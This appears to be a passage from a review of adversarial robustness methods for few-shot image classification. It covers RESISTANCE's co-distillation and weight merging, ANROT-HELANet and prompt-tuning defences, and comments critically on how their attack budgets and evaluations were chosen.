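Dong and colleagues tested the method with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS and report that it clearly outperformed earlier defences. They computed the attacks through both the backbone and the purifier. An attack that ignores the purifier can make the purifier look much better than it is, as happened with the anomaly detector that Khan and Krawczyk defended.

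Two years later, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024) combined the two sides of the dispute over episodes in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation*. Their method, RESISTANCE, trains two copies of a network at a budget of 8/255. One compares queries with prototypes in episodes, much as in adversarial querying, while the other learns all the meta-training classes at once. They found that the copies lost accuracy at different rates as the budget rose from 0 to 16/255. The episodic copy often split a class into several clusters that overlapped with other classes, so weak attacks could cross the boundaries. The other copy separated the classes more clearly.

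The program merges the copies into a third network after each step. With θ_s for the episodic weights, θ_c for the others and θ_u for the merged ones, the update is

θ_u ← βθ_u + (1 − β)[γθ_s + (1 − γ)θ_c].

The method periodically copies the merged weights back into the two networks to keep them from drifting apart. It also lowers the learning rate of whichever network is more robust. For example, if the attack disturbs one network's predictions twice as much as the other's, a typical setting would cut the more robust network's learning rate to 40%. At test time, the learner freezes the merged network and fits a logistic regression head to the support images.

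Dong and colleagues report that RESISTANCE beat earlier methods on both clean and robust accuracy. This suggests that a backbone learns somewhat different things from episodes than from ordinary training. But the merging formula is also a form of weight averaging, and weight averaging alone raised the calibrated method's robust accuracy by 3 points. Showing that the combination matters would require comparing it with each copy averaged separately.

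ANROT-HELANet, from Lee and colleagues in 2025, compares classes as probability distributions instead of single prototypes and trains on both adversarial and random noise. Its reported accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet is 78.0% at ε = 0.10 and 66.0% at ε = 0.30. These figures come from the one-step attack on feature maps described earlier, so they are not comparable with the results above and are no evidence that the method beats adversarial querying. The row for ε = 0.05 probably shows clean accuracy, because it gives exactly the clean figure, 88.1%, for the networks with and without adversarial training. Without adversarial training, accuracy falls by 38 points at ε = 0.10, so the attack is unlikely to have no effect at ε = 0.05.

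### Recent work and its budgets

More recent work has mostly moved from meta-trained classifiers to image-text models, where developers adapt learned prompts to attacked support images, often with smaller perturbation budgets. *FedAPT* (2025), which trains such prompts across several organisations without pooling their data, used a budget of 1/255 for both training and testing. This is one brightness level, an eighth of the budget in most of the results above. The test attack was otherwise strong, running 100 steps of PGD.

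*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) proposes training a pair of prompts with a penalty that keeps them distinct, to stop the model from relying on misleading shortcuts. Across 11 datasets, the best version averaged a combined score of 19.96% with one image per class, 24.78% with four and 30.11% with 16. It outscored the other methods at every number of images, though its score with one image per class was still low. These scores cannot be judged against the 20% floor, which applies only to 5-way tasks.

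Researchers now test defences for ordinary classifiers against a broader set of attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. It also counts the images that are classified correctly under every attack except AutoAttack, which is stricter than taking the lowest accuracy under any one of them. The main results for adversarial querying, R-MAML and the calibrated centroid classifier come from PGD with only 10 or 20 steps. Running AutoAttack on all three, with the same perturbation budget and backbone, would be more informative than another small gain under PGD.
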